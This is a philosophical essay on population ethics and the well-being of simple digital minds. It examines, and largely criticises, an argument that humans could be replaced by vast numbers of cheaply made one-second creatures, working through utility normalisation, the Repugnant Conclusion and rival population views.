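He avoids this result by distinguishing two kinds of wanting. People want something in the first sense if they are motivated to bring it about, and in the second if they also find the prospect appealing. President George H. W. Bush said he hadn't wanted to accept some of the Democratic leaders' demands but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. Bush was obviously motivated to accept them, so he must have meant that the prospect didn't appeal to him.

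Heathwood and the philosopher Wayne Sumner argue that only desires with this appeal matter for well-being. Their view explains why someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza makes a small sacrifice, even though she does what she is most motivated to do. Mogensen thinks the appeal is a positive emotion or similar state, or at least a disposition to have one. Neither the program nor Samsung has such a state or disposition, so neither benefits from getting what it wants.

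Mogensen doesn't think these emotions have to be conscious. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they affected how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Critics reply that the participants' feelings may have changed too slightly or too briefly for them to notice.

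Kagan imagines robots on another planet that have friends and families but no conscious experience. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would clearly be wrong for him to go on. Mogensen agrees, but suspects that we respond to the mother's desperation and not just to the fact that she has goals. He gives the example only a little weight, because it is hard to imagine desperation that nobody feels.

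The philosopher David Chalmers reverses the example with creatures he calls philosophical Vulcans, which are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They still pursue serious intellectual and moral goals. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill any number of them for a tiny benefit to creatures that do have such feelings.

Vulcans apparently matter even though nothing feels good to them, which might seem to support P2. Mogensen replies that Vulcans without emotion could deserve respect even if nothing could benefit them, or that their lives could contain goods other than satisfied desires. The replacement argument needs a claim about benefit, and the wrongness of killing a Vulcan doesn't show that creating one and giving it what it wants makes the world better.

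Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more willing to say that machines have well-being. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a memory that stores observations, plans and goals as ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents, asked them what they would like to do and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have desires on most accounts of desire, so desire theories imply that they can have well-being.

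They argue against the view that well-being requires consciousness by imagining a being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. Suppose it then starts to see a uniform white field and experiences nothing else. If getting what it wanted did it no good before, seeing the white field would hardly change that, and neither would a constant mild pleasure unconnected with anything it did.

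This is a good argument against requiring only that a creature be conscious in some way, but it doesn't refute the view that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she has feelings about the thing she wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider it ad hoc to invent a special conscious kind of desire to exclude machines. But Bush's remark and the slice of pizza give a reason, unrelated to machines, to distinguish kinds of desire.

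They also consider Heathwood's point that mere urges don't count. They suggest that a desire may count if it results from reasoning about how to achieve one's goals, rather than from something like a chemical addiction. The program that compares switches would pass this test because it works out which switch best serves its goal, but it fails Mogensen's test because it has no emotions. The one-second creatures that take the fewest resources to make, which have no feelings, therefore have well-being by the first test but not by Mogensen's.

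Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't want to include companies either. They argue that something doesn't have desires of its own if other people's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppet, for example, does what it does because of the puppeteer's beliefs and desires. Similarly, if Microsoft sues Google, that is because a lawyer has beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. This condition doesn't exclude the switch program, because nobody has to think about the program's choices while it makes them.

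They present their conclusion about AI systems as a serious possibility, not a certainty, and say it would be reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some current systems have well-being. Others disagree. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of all three theories do not imply that any current system has well-being. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, holds that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, should remain a requirement for welfare.

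### Which theories keep P2

P2 holds for every utility function only if all desires count and no feelings are necessary. Anyone who defends it in this form has to say that the woman benefits when the stranger she once met recovers without her knowing, that the addict should be grateful, and that a program that switches itself off on schedule has had a good life.

The replacement argument requires only that some creatures are easy to satisfy and have good lives when they get what they want. A designer could give a creature a desire about its own life that it endorses, feels enthusiastic about and fulfils before it dies. A desire theorist would find it hard to deny that this creature benefits. She could object that its wish is silly or that its life contains nothing worthwhile, but then she would be relying on an objective list.

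Hedonists can reject P2 and still face a version of the argument. Ghatanathoah also describes mice that people keep permanently drugged with heroin, and a hedonist has to agree that a mouse has a good life if it feels far more pleasure than pain, whatever its utility function is.

Objective-list theorists can reject both P2 and the hedonist's replacement for it, unless pleasure or satisfied desire is on their list. But they must then say that a creature that is delighted with its life and wants nothing more is badly off. Parfit ends his appendix with a compromise that partly avoids this problem. He suggests that what is good for people may be to have things like knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and that having them and wanting them each have little or no value without the other. On this view, the one-second creature would gain almost nothing, but neither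 would a cow enjoying the sun, and many people think a cow's life can go well.

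## Comparing the one-second creature's well-being with a human's

Ghatanathoah claims that creating and killing the one-second creature would yield "huge amounts of utility". Even if P2 is right and the creature has a good life, that life could contain only a tiny amount of good, like a sip of tea. According to P3, the amount is large on a scale that also measures human lives. If we know that the creature got everything it wanted, we can compare its life with other lives it could have had, but not with anyone else's.

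### What a utility function leaves open

*Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, gives the standard theorem that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. This means we can multiply all its numbers by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, and it will still represent the same choices. The hiker who gave 10 to a dry day in the mountains, 0 to a wet one and 6 to a day at home would behave no differently if the numbers were 1,003, 3 and 603. With an even chance of rain, the mountains would have an expected value of 503, less than the 603 for home, so she would still stay at home.

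Sums of utility across different creatures are less stable when utilities are rescaled. Suppose one world contains a single human with a utility of 80, and another contains a hundred satisfied one-second creatures. The table keeps the human's utility fixed and rescales the creatures' utilities.

| Creature's utility if satisfied | Creature's utility if not | Sum with one human | Sum with 100 satisfied creatures |
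|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | 5 | 80 | 600 |
| −1 | −2 | 80 | −100 |

All four rows describe the same creature, making the same choices. Halving its numbers changes the unit, and that alone makes the human's world rank higher. Adding 5 or subtracting 2 moves the zero point, and in the last row each satisfied creature makes the world worse.

The position of zero on the well-being scale doesn't matter if the same people will exist whatever we do. Adding 5 to each of a hundred people's scores adds 500 to the total for every option, so the ranking stays the same. But the replacement argument compares one human with millions of creatures, so adding 5 to every score would add 5 to one world's total and many millions to the other's.

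List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, separates three questions about two people: who is better off, whose gain is larger, and whether each is above or below a zero that means the same for both. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities alone are not enough to answer any of them. A total utilitarian who compares populations of different sizes needs a common unit and a common zero, with which she could answer all three.

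List thinks comparisons are possible even though the evidence doesn't settle them. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that several conflicting translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do. People translate anyway, because they follow long-standing conventions about which translation to use. Similarly, we could assume that certain observable signs always go with certain amounts of well-being. This works reasonably well between humans. For example, we can tell that someone who finds Marmite revolting gains more from a switch to chocolate crêpes than a Marmite lover loses. It may not work for a creature that lives for one second on a computer, which may have no face or habits to observe.

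A reader raised this problem in the comments on Ghatanathoah's post, *Population ethics shouldn't be about maximizing*. Ghatanathoah replied that people compare each other's well-being every day through empathy, which would be unlikely to have evolved if such comparisons were impossible. The reader agreed that this works between humans, who want similar things, but pointed out that Ghatanathoah's test for a paperclip maximiser, whether it has added to the world's paperclips, sets a zero point but no unit of measurement. Ghatanathoah admitted having trouble comparing a maximiser that has made some paperclips with a human who has a very good life. The same difficulty arises with the one-second creature.

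Another commenter denied that anyone can say objectively that a dollar is worth ten times as much to Alice as to Bob. The commenter could only report caring ten times as much about Alice's gain. On this view, P3 describes how much the speaker cares about one-second creatures. The commenter would accept killing a human population to make room for a large enough population with lives barely worth living, but would not harm humans to benefit paperclip maximisers.

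### The zero-one rule

One simple way to build a common scale is to give everyone's best outcome a 1 and everyone's worst outcome a 0. The new number for an outcome *x* is

(*u*(*x*) − *u*(worst)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(worst))

Rescaling *u* no longer makes any difference, because the added constant and the multiplier both cancel out.

Suppose a woman's utility function gives 100 to the best life she can imagine, −100 to the worst and 40 to the very good life she actually has. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, her life scores (40 + 100) / 200 = 0.7. A one-second creature might have the threshold function, which gives 1 to a life of about one second and 0 to anything else. If it lives for about one second, it scores 1, so on this scale it is better off than she is.

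Economists call adding up these scores relative utilitarianism. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Dhillon and Mertens derived it from axioms about social choice, and Karni defended it by appeal to impartiality. One drawback, which the economist Kenneth Arrow had already noticed, is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose Ann gives 10 to a picnic and 6 to a museum, and Ben gives 6 to the picnic and 10 to the museum. The two options tie. If a sewer tour is added, and Ann gives it 0 and Ben gives it 5, the picnic scores 1 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben, while the museum scores 0.6 and 1. The museum then wins by 1.6 to 1.2.

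The rule also puts the zero in the wrong place for a total utilitarian. A life at −90 on the woman's own scale would be close to the worst she can imagine, but it scores 0.05, so adding it to the world would count as an improvement. If a life at 0 on her own scale is neither good nor bad for her, we can correct this by subtracting 0.5 from all her scores, which leaves her actual life at 0.2. We don't know what to subtract for the creature, because it would choose the same switch whether missing its second is neutral or as bad as getting it is good. If missing it is neutral, we subtract nothing and the creature's satisfied life stays at 1. If missing it is as bad as getting it is good, we subtract 0.5, which leaves that life at 0.5.

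Some utility functions, such as the creature's distance function, have no worst outcome, so there is nothing to which we could assign the 0.

### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that anyone who identifies well-being with satisfied preferences has to use the zero-one rule. On that theory, utility is only a position in someone's ranking of outcomes. If Ira and Jill each get the outcome they rank last, neither has any preferences satisfied, so they are equally badly off. Someone who insists that Jill is worse off must be measuring something else, such as how miserable she feels. Likewise, two people who both get the outcome they rank first must be equally well off.

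Hausman supports this by imagining that Jill's preferences change to match Ira's while her level of well-being stays the same. Suppose both have their top outcomes, and someone claims that Jill was better off than Ira before the change. After the change, they have the same preferences, equally satisfied, so they must be equally well off. Jill's well-being would then have fallen to Ira's level, which contradicts the assumption that it stayed the same.

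Positions between the top and the bottom are harder to compare. Counting the alternatives a person ranks below the one she has is unreliable, because the count depends on how finely we divide the alternatives, and there are infinitely many if we include gambles. Hausman concludes that we can compare these positions only if each person's preferences fit a utility function with a highest and a lowest value, and few people's preferences come close to that.

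He also rejects Arrow's suggestion that we imagine being each person in turn and ask which we would prefer to be. A human would almost certainly rather be herself than the one-second creature, but this reflects only her own preferences. If she imagines having the creature's preferences, she no longer wants eighty years of life. She then has two rankings, one from each set of preferences, and still needs a way to compare them.

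Hausman's argument would imply that a satisfied one-second creature is as well off as any human could be, as P3 requires. But he uses it as a reductio of the view that well-being consists in satisfied preferences, which he thinks is false because people at the same place in their preference rankings are plainly not always equally well off. Anyone who uses his argument to defend P3 therefore has to explain why it doesn't refute P2.

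In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), a note on Hausman's article, Weintraub argues that his case for the zero-one rule fails. She adds that if a theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, as Hausman requires, other plausible theories face difficulties too.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, also deny that the zero-one rule is the only option. They discuss an alternative that the economist Amartya Sen proposed only to show that the zero-one rule has no special claim to fairness. It gives the worst outcome a 0 and makes the utilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. They do this by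 dividing each person's utilities by the square root of their variance.

These rules can give considerably different results for the one-second creature. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely outcomes. A human's utility rises in equal steps from the worst outcome to the best, while the creature is either satisfied or not. The table shows the creature's gain from being satisfied as a multiple of the human's gain from moving from the worst outcome to the best.

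| | 1 outcome satisfies the creature | 50 outcomes do | 99 outcomes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sen's alternative | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal variance | 2.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |

The first and last columns are mirror images, with a single good outcome in one and a single bad one in the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's alternative because it treats such mirror images differently. They reject the zero-one rule because it gives too much influence to functions that sort nearly everything into two classes, as the creature's threshold function does.

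Their example concerns moral theories, which pose the same problem of comparison. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under the zero-one rule, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. The rule therefore forbids her to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

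Equal variance reduces the weight of two-valued functions in cases like Sophie's, but it does little to weaken P3 because the replacement argument involves so many creatures. Even at 0.58 each, fifty million of them would easily outweigh one human.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour equal variance because it gives each theory or person an equal say, but they accept that someone could adopt it for fairness without believing that everyone's preferences are equally strong. A committee might give a fanatic and a moderate one vote each while knowing that the fanatic cares more. P3 is a claim about how much good the creature's life contains, so adopting equal variance for fairness can't support it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of their collaborators, describes the search for a principled way to normalise each function separately as having failed in a certain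 sense.

A newer approach measures everyone's utility in a shared unit that lies outside their minds. If an extra pound always raises everyone's utility by the same amount, a pound can serve as the unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, extend this idea from money to any systematic change in the state of the world that everyone values at the same rate. They find that the same people's preferences may allow several such units, and that different units can produce different rankings of outcomes, so choosing a unit takes further economic or moral judgement. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that the resulting numbers reflect what anyone feels. Their theory doesn't cover the one-second creature, because it assumes that some small change could always make an individual slightly better off, and the creature can't be made better off once it is satisfied.

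### Thermostats, complexity and feeling

Shulman and Bostrom object that rules of this kind depend only on the structure of preferences, not on the mind that has them. A digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. Under the zero-one rule, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees would score 1, higher than the woman with the very good life.

A commenter discussing Hausman's article similarly objected that a bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best would be as good as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences of a morally relevant kind. Someone who thinks desires count only if they involve feelings can exclude thermostats, and probably bacteria. But the rule would still give full weight to the simplest creature that met this requirement.

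We could instead give simpler minds less weight, but we would have to decide how much less. The first commenter suggested that moral weight might be proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power. Suppose a creature has a millionth as many neurons as a human. If the power is 1, the creature gets a millionth of a human's moral weight, and fifty million such creatures count as fifty humans. If the power is one half, it gets a thousandth, and they count as fifty thousand humans. Either way, the creatures together count for more than one human, so giving simpler minds less weight doesn't by itself protect the human.

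Shulman and Bostrom also complain that these rules leave out the "emotional gloss" by which we judge how strongly people want things. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1997) argued that economists should go back to talking about happiness instead of preference, and that we can measure happiness on a meaningful scale and compare it between people. On this approach, we would ask how good the creature's second feels, which we can't learn from its utility function.

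The creature's one second of life might feel extremely good. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that humans evolved to feel stronger pains than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers wouldn't face this constraint and might be able to create pleasures at least as intense as the worst agony, though the creature would have only one second to enjoy them.

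### Counting lives or counting time

An 80-year human life lasts about 2.52 billion seconds. Suppose the good in a life is its level of well-being multiplied by its duration. If the creature's level is the same as a human's, its one-second life contains about one 2.52-billionth as much good as the human's. Now suppose instead that each fully satisfied life counts as 1, however short it is. If one creature follows another without a break for 80 years, their lives together contain as much good as one human life by the first method, but count as about 2.52 billion by the second.

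| | One creature | A succession lasting 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Level times duration | 1/2,520,000,000 of a human life | 1 human life |
| Each satisfied life counts as 1 | 1 human life | 2,520,000,000 human lives |

In the invented example, a human life contains a million units of well-being and uses resources that could make fifty million creatures. If we count time, each creature contributes about 0.0004 units and all fifty million contribute about 20,000, so replacing the human is a large loss. Replacement would break even only if each creature needed so few resources that the human's resources could make 2.52 billion of them.

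Someone who weighs well-being by how long it lasts could still defend P3 by supposing that the creature's well-being is more intense than a human's. For one creature to match a whole human life, its well-being during its one second would have to be 2.52 billion times the human level.

If the creature thought a million times faster than a human, its one second would hold over eleven days of thought. If those days count in full, only about 2,520 such creatures would match an 80-year human life. Shulman and Bostrom think this subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. Mogensen disagrees in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), at least about pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

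He first distinguishes how long an experience feels from how long someone believes it lasted. A person who has six minutes of pain but believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. So if subjective time matters, it must be because the experience itself feels longer.

On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen argues that if nothing else changes, faster thoughts don't make a pain of the same intensity any worse. He reaches the same conclusion about a second theory, which ties felt duration to how quickly a mind processes what it perceives, but he concedes that felt duration might matter more on some other theory. If he is right about both theories and the point extends to pleasure, speeding up the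 creature's thoughts wouldn't in itself make its one second of life any better.

Counting lives makes speed and intensity irrelevant, but it has the strange consequence that the total would keep growing as the lives got shorter, even if the computer running them did the same amount of work. Two creatures that each want and get one second of life would be worth twice as much as one creature that wants and gets two seconds. Creatures that want half a second would double the total again, and creatures that want a millisecond would multiply it by another five hundred.

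Counting lives would also depend on where one life ends and the next begins. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the same AI hardware and software can serve many roles, which makes it hard to tell how many beings have moral claims. If so, we might be unable to say whether a computer had run a billion short-lived creatures or one long-lived mind with a billion brief episodes. Counting time would give the same total in both cases, provided the experiences were the same.

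Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts how long after the first digital mind such minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. They acknowledge that the question assumes the two kinds of mind can be compared at least roughly. They limited the question to digital minds with roughly human welfare capacity or more. One participant expected simpler minds with a lower capacity to come first.

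A hedonist has no reason to count each satisfied life as 1, since a longer pleasure is better than a shorter one of the same intensity. Neither does a desire theorist who adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, because a human satisfies many thousands in eighty years and the creature satisfies one. The most natural defender of counting this way is someone who counts only preferences about a whole life and thinks that everyone who gets her first choice is equally well off. She would have to accept that a woman who wants ninety good years, and gets them, gains no more from her life than the creature gains from its one second. She could reply that extra years are good only for those who want them. Her best argument for treating everyone who gets her first choice as equally well off is Hausman's, though he took that result as a reason to reject her theory of well-being.

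## Whether adding satisfied creatures makes the world better

According to P4, creating lives improves the world in proportion to their total well-being. Ghatanathoah rejects this premise because of three cases in which humans share the world with newcomers. Each step looks like an improvement, but the humans end up extinct.

### The benign addition cases

Each case begins with a large human population whose lives are very good. Somebody adds a second population with lives barely worth living, and every human becomes slightly better off. Philosophers call this a benign addition, whereas a mere addition would leave the humans as they were. Well-being then moves from the humans to the newcomers. After many rounds, there are a few humans and an enormous number of newcomers, all with lives barely worth living.

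The usual version of the puzzle doesn't specify what the newcomers are like, and readers tend to picture ordinary people. Ghatanathoah changes only this detail. In the first case, the newcomers are paperclip maximisers that each want a slightly different kind of paperclip. A machine that wants silver paperclips gains nothing from a purple plastic one, so no machine's life rises above the minimum by accident. In the second case, they are mice or lizards that feel slightly more pleasure than pain. In the third, they are human sociopaths who don't care about other people but for some reason can't hurt them.

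Then an asteroid approaches. People can deflect it just enough to save either the humans or the newcomers. Everyone has the same level of well-being, so it seems right to save the larger group, and the humans die.

Ghatanathoah conceded that paperclip maximisers probably have no well-being. If so, only the animals and the sociopaths are left. The animal case resembles an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) in *Taking Life*, a chapter on killing animals. The essayist Leslie Stephen had claimed that the pig has the strongest interest in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be no pigs. Singer replies that if creating happy animals is good, we should apparently eliminate almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals.

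### The steps in numbers

Suppose a thousand humans each have a well-being of 100. We add a million creatures with a well-being of 1 on the same scale, and this raises each human to 101. Then we redistribute well-being, in a way that also increases the total, until everyone has 1.2.

| | Humans | Creatures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human world | 1,000 at 100 | none | 100,000 |
| Mixed world | 1,000 at 101 | 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 |
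| Equal world | 1,000 at 1.2 | 1,000,000 at 1.2 | 1,201,200 |

A total utilitarian has to prefer the equal world because its total is highest. But one can reach the same result without adding anything up across populations of different sizes, by using three principles:

- Benign addition: making everyone better off and adding lives with positive well-being improves the world. This makes the mixed world better than the human world.
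- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two worlds have the same number of inhabitants, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution, that world is better. This makes the equal world better than the mixed one.
- Transitivity: if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. This makes the equal world better than the human one.

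This derivation of the Repugnant Conclusion works however good the human lives are. If *n* humans start at level *h*, the same steps work for any number of creatures above 5*n*(*h* − 0.2). For a thousand humans at level 100, the threshold is 499,000 creatures. Parfit's original formulation, as Ryberg (2019) quotes it in *Repugnant Conclusion*, concerns at least ten billion people. For ten billion humans at level 100, the threshold is about five trillion creatures.

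So rejecting total utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the equal world. One has to reject at least one of the three principles, and each is more plausible than P4. Huemer (2008) accepts the result in *In Defence of Repugnance*. He calls the argument a proof and thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is among the best candidates for revision.

In the equal world, the thousand humans have 1,200 units between them and the creatures have 1,200,000. If the asteroid kills the humans, the remaining total is still twelve times the total when humans were alone and flourishing.

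Ghatanathoah doesn't want to reject the second step, because most people think humans should accept some loss to prevent suffering in animals or sociopaths who already exist. Ghatanathoah therefore rejects benign addition, along with the weaker principle that merely adding worthwhile lives can't make the world worse.

### How rival views rank the three worlds

Three of the main views in population ethics give each world a score. In the formulas, *N* is the number of individuals and *Q* is their average well-being. The critical-level view counts only the well-being above some fixed level, here 5.

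| View | Formula | Human world | Mixed world | Equal world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *N* × *Q* | 100,000 | 1,101,000 | 1,201,200 |
| Average | *Q* | 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Critical-level | *N* × (*Q* − 5) | 95,000 | −3,904,000 | −3,803,800 |

On the average view, the human world ranks first by a wide margin. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, points out that the argument fails at its first step on this view, because adding the creatures lowers the average.

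It does this only because the creatures score lower than the humans. But on the zero-one scale, a woman with a very good life scored 0.7 and a satisfied one-second creature scored 1. If a thousand humans live at 0.7, adding a million such creatures raises the average to 0.9997. A world that only ever contained one creature, for one second, would score 1, higher than a world with any number of humans at 0.7. On the average view, the argument would work even if the creatures took many resources to make, so it could do without P5, the premise about resources.

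The average covers everyone who ever lives, so killing the humans wouldn't remove them from it. If dying early halved the humans' scores, the average with a million creatures would still be about 0.9994. The average view is therefore a poor defence against replacement for anyone who accepts the strongest form of P3, that a satisfied creature is as well off as any human.

Another problem with the average view is that it can favor adding a person whose life is bad for her over adding people whose lives are worth living. This is called the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) start with ten people at a welfare level of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so the average view ranks the first addition as better.

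A second problem is that the value of a new life depends on unrelated lives. Whether a couple should have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Ghatanathoah acknowledges the same difficulty and can't find a principle that rejects mere addition without implying that creating a very happy person is bad if even happier people lived long ago.

The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages, so that the welfare of ancient Egyptians doesn't affect whether adding people today makes the world better. Tarsney and colleagues show that this method can favour a change that harms everyone. Suppose two people with welfare levels of 21 and 31 are born in one period and a third, with 11, in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is born in the later period instead and everyone loses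 one unit, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45.

### Critical levels and short lives

The critical-level view also ranks the human world first. It subtracts the critical level once for every life, which especially reduces the value of short lives. In the earlier example, fifty million one-second creatures worth one unit each replaced a human life worth a million. With a critical level of one unit, the creatures would be worth 50,000,000 × (1 − 1) = 0.

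A designer could respond by making fewer creatures with better lives. With the same resources she might make five million with ten units each, worth 5,000,000 × (10 − 1) = 45 million in total. A critical level therefore rules out lives with very few units, but it doesn't rule out replacing humans with something more efficient.

The critical-level view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 5, adding a million creatures at welfare level 1 lowers the total value by four million units. Adding a thousand people in torment at −100 lowers it by only 105,000, so on this view it would be the better choice.

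A critical range avoids this verdict. We calculate each world's score at every level between, say, 0 and 5, and call one world better than another only if it scores higher at all of them. The equal world scores higher than the human world at level 0 but lower at level 5, so neither is better. Adding the tormented people is also no longer better than adding the creatures. But this view can't justify many people's firm belief that the human world is better.

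### Counting only those who exist anyway

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On a simple version, we compare two worlds by looking at those who exist in both and adding up their gains and losses:

Σ (*w*₁(*i*) − *w*₂(*i*))

where *w*₁(*i*) and *w*₂(*i*) are individual *i*'s well-being in the two worlds. Creatures that exist in only one of them don't count, so creating them is worth nothing in itself.

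This rule ranks the three worlds in a circle. The mixed world beats the human world by 1,000, because each human gains one unit. The equal world beats the mixed world by 100,200, because everyone exists in both and the creatures gain more than the humans lose. But the human world beats the equal world by 98,800, because only the humans exist in both and each is 98.8 units better off in the human world.

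A person-affecting view needs a further rule to break the circle, and that rule may not favour the humans. The online essay *Repugnance and replacement* notes that even some person-affecting views imply the Repugnant Conclusion when a benign addition is a third option. Many also allow, in principle, killing humans with excellent lives to make room for far better-off beings. The exceptions the essay names include presentism, which counts only those alive now, and narrow necessitarianism, which counts only those who will exist whatever we choose.

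On presentism, the humans should create the creatures, since that takes them from 100 to 101. But once the creatures are alive, they count too, so on the same view the humans should then move to the equal world. A commenter on Ghatanathoah's post suggested that the humans could refuse to redistribute because they would never have created the creatures if they had expected to share. The commenter appealed to timeless decision theory, on which an agent should choose as if deciding for everyone who predicts or repeats its reasoning, including its earlier self. In effect, the humans would be keeping to a policy that made the creation worthwhile, though the creatures have to live with that policy and never agreed to it.

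Counting only those who exist anyway also gives the wrong answer when people are choosing who will exist. Singer adapts an example of Parfit's about two women. One is pregnant and can take a harmless pill to prevent a disability in her child. The other hasn't conceived yet and can avoid a similar disability by waiting three months, but she would then have a different child. Most people think it would be wrong for the first woman not to take the pill and for the second not to wait. Yet if the second woman doesn't wait, her child will have a life worth living and could not have existed without the disability, so she will have made nobody worse off.

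On a strict version, it is also hard to explain why creating a child who will only suffer is bad, because she doesn't exist until somebody creates her. Many philosophers therefore add an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. In its simplest form, the asymmetry implies that a world of excellent lives is worse than an empty one if a few people in it have a disease that makes their lives not worth living.

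### Singer's moral ledger

Singer offers a different reason to think the one-second creature adds nothing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had asked him why newly created preferences couldn't outweigh a person's desire to live, if other people's existing preferences can. Singer replied that satisfying an existing desire is good, but creating a desire in order to satisfy it adds nothing. We give water to a thirsty person, but we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house. People do take a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but they do it for the extra pleasure, which they already wanted.

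He compares a new desire to a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the desire only cancels the debit. If the one-second creature's wish has a strength of 1, making the creature puts −1 in the ledger, and its death a second later brings the balance back to 0, so the total for a trillion such creatures is also 0.

The ledger also supports Parfit's verdict on the drug addict. The craving and the injection cancel out, leaving only his frustrated wish not to be an addict, so he is 5 worse off every day instead of 45 better off.

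Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues for a similar view, which he calls antifrustrationism. He assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it, and holds that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). A world's value is then minus the sum of its frustrated preferences, so the one-second creature again adds nothing.

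The problem with the ledger is that it gives human lives a negative value. Suppose a woman has 10,000 equally strong desires in her lifetime and satisfies 9,900 of them. If each satisfied desire counts as +1 and each unsatisfied one as −1, her total is 9,800. The ledger counts satisfied desires as 0, so her total is −100, which implies that it would have been better if she had never existed. It implies the same about anyone who dies with a wish unfulfilled.

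This makes the ledger hard to use against the replacement argument. It removes the gain from creating one-second creatures, but if we have to choose between humans and creatures as our successors, the creatures would still be the better choice. A hundred children like this woman would score −10,000, while the creatures would score 0, the same as having no successors.

Singer recognizes the problem and tests his intuitions by comparing two imaginary universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any creatures that can feel. In the Peopled Universe, several billion people enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work and great music, though they can't satisfy all their desires. The Peopled Universe seems obviously better to him. He allows that a preference utilitarian could deny this and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to have children.

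His own solution is to add a second kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as the value of pleasure, knowledge or friendship. Human lives can then make the world better, but so can the lives of some simple creatures. He considers a Happy Sheep Universe, where sheep graze, play, reproduce and die without pain, and thinks that it too is better than the Nonsentient one. A hedonist would rank it above the Peopled Universe if it contained more pleasure after subtracting pain. The one-second creature would add whatever value its second of experience had, but its satisfied wish would add none.

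McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that this combination is unstable. If the second kind of value can outweigh frustrated desires, enough of it can also outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living. If it can't, having children is wrong, because every child will have some frustrated desires. Singer admits he has no account of how to weigh the two kinds of value against each other.

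McMahan also thinks the example of thirst is misleading. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if a person is going to stay alive, and categorical desires, which give her a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, though McMahan adds that drinking can be an intense pleasure for someone dehydrated enough. Wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up can be categorical. We begin life without desires, so if acquiring and satisfying them only returned us to zero, nobody's life could be worth living on a view that measures lives by preferences. He concludes that satisfying a new categorical desire must be a positive good, even if the individual who has it was newly created.

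This is a strong objection to Fehige, who has no second kind of value to appeal to. It also restores some of the one-second creature's value, because its wish to live for a second is a reason to stay alive for that second. A defender of the ledger could reply that the wish is more like thirst, since the creature's makers created the need only to remove it.

### The evidence from family size

Ghatanathoah argues against mere addition with an example from everyday life. Many people have fewer children than they could because they don't think they could look after more. If adding worthwhile lives can't make things worse, it would be acceptable for them to have more children and neglect them, since many neglected children grow up to have lives worth living. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, even if the parents made a profit from welfare payments, which would turn the mere addition into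 a benign one.

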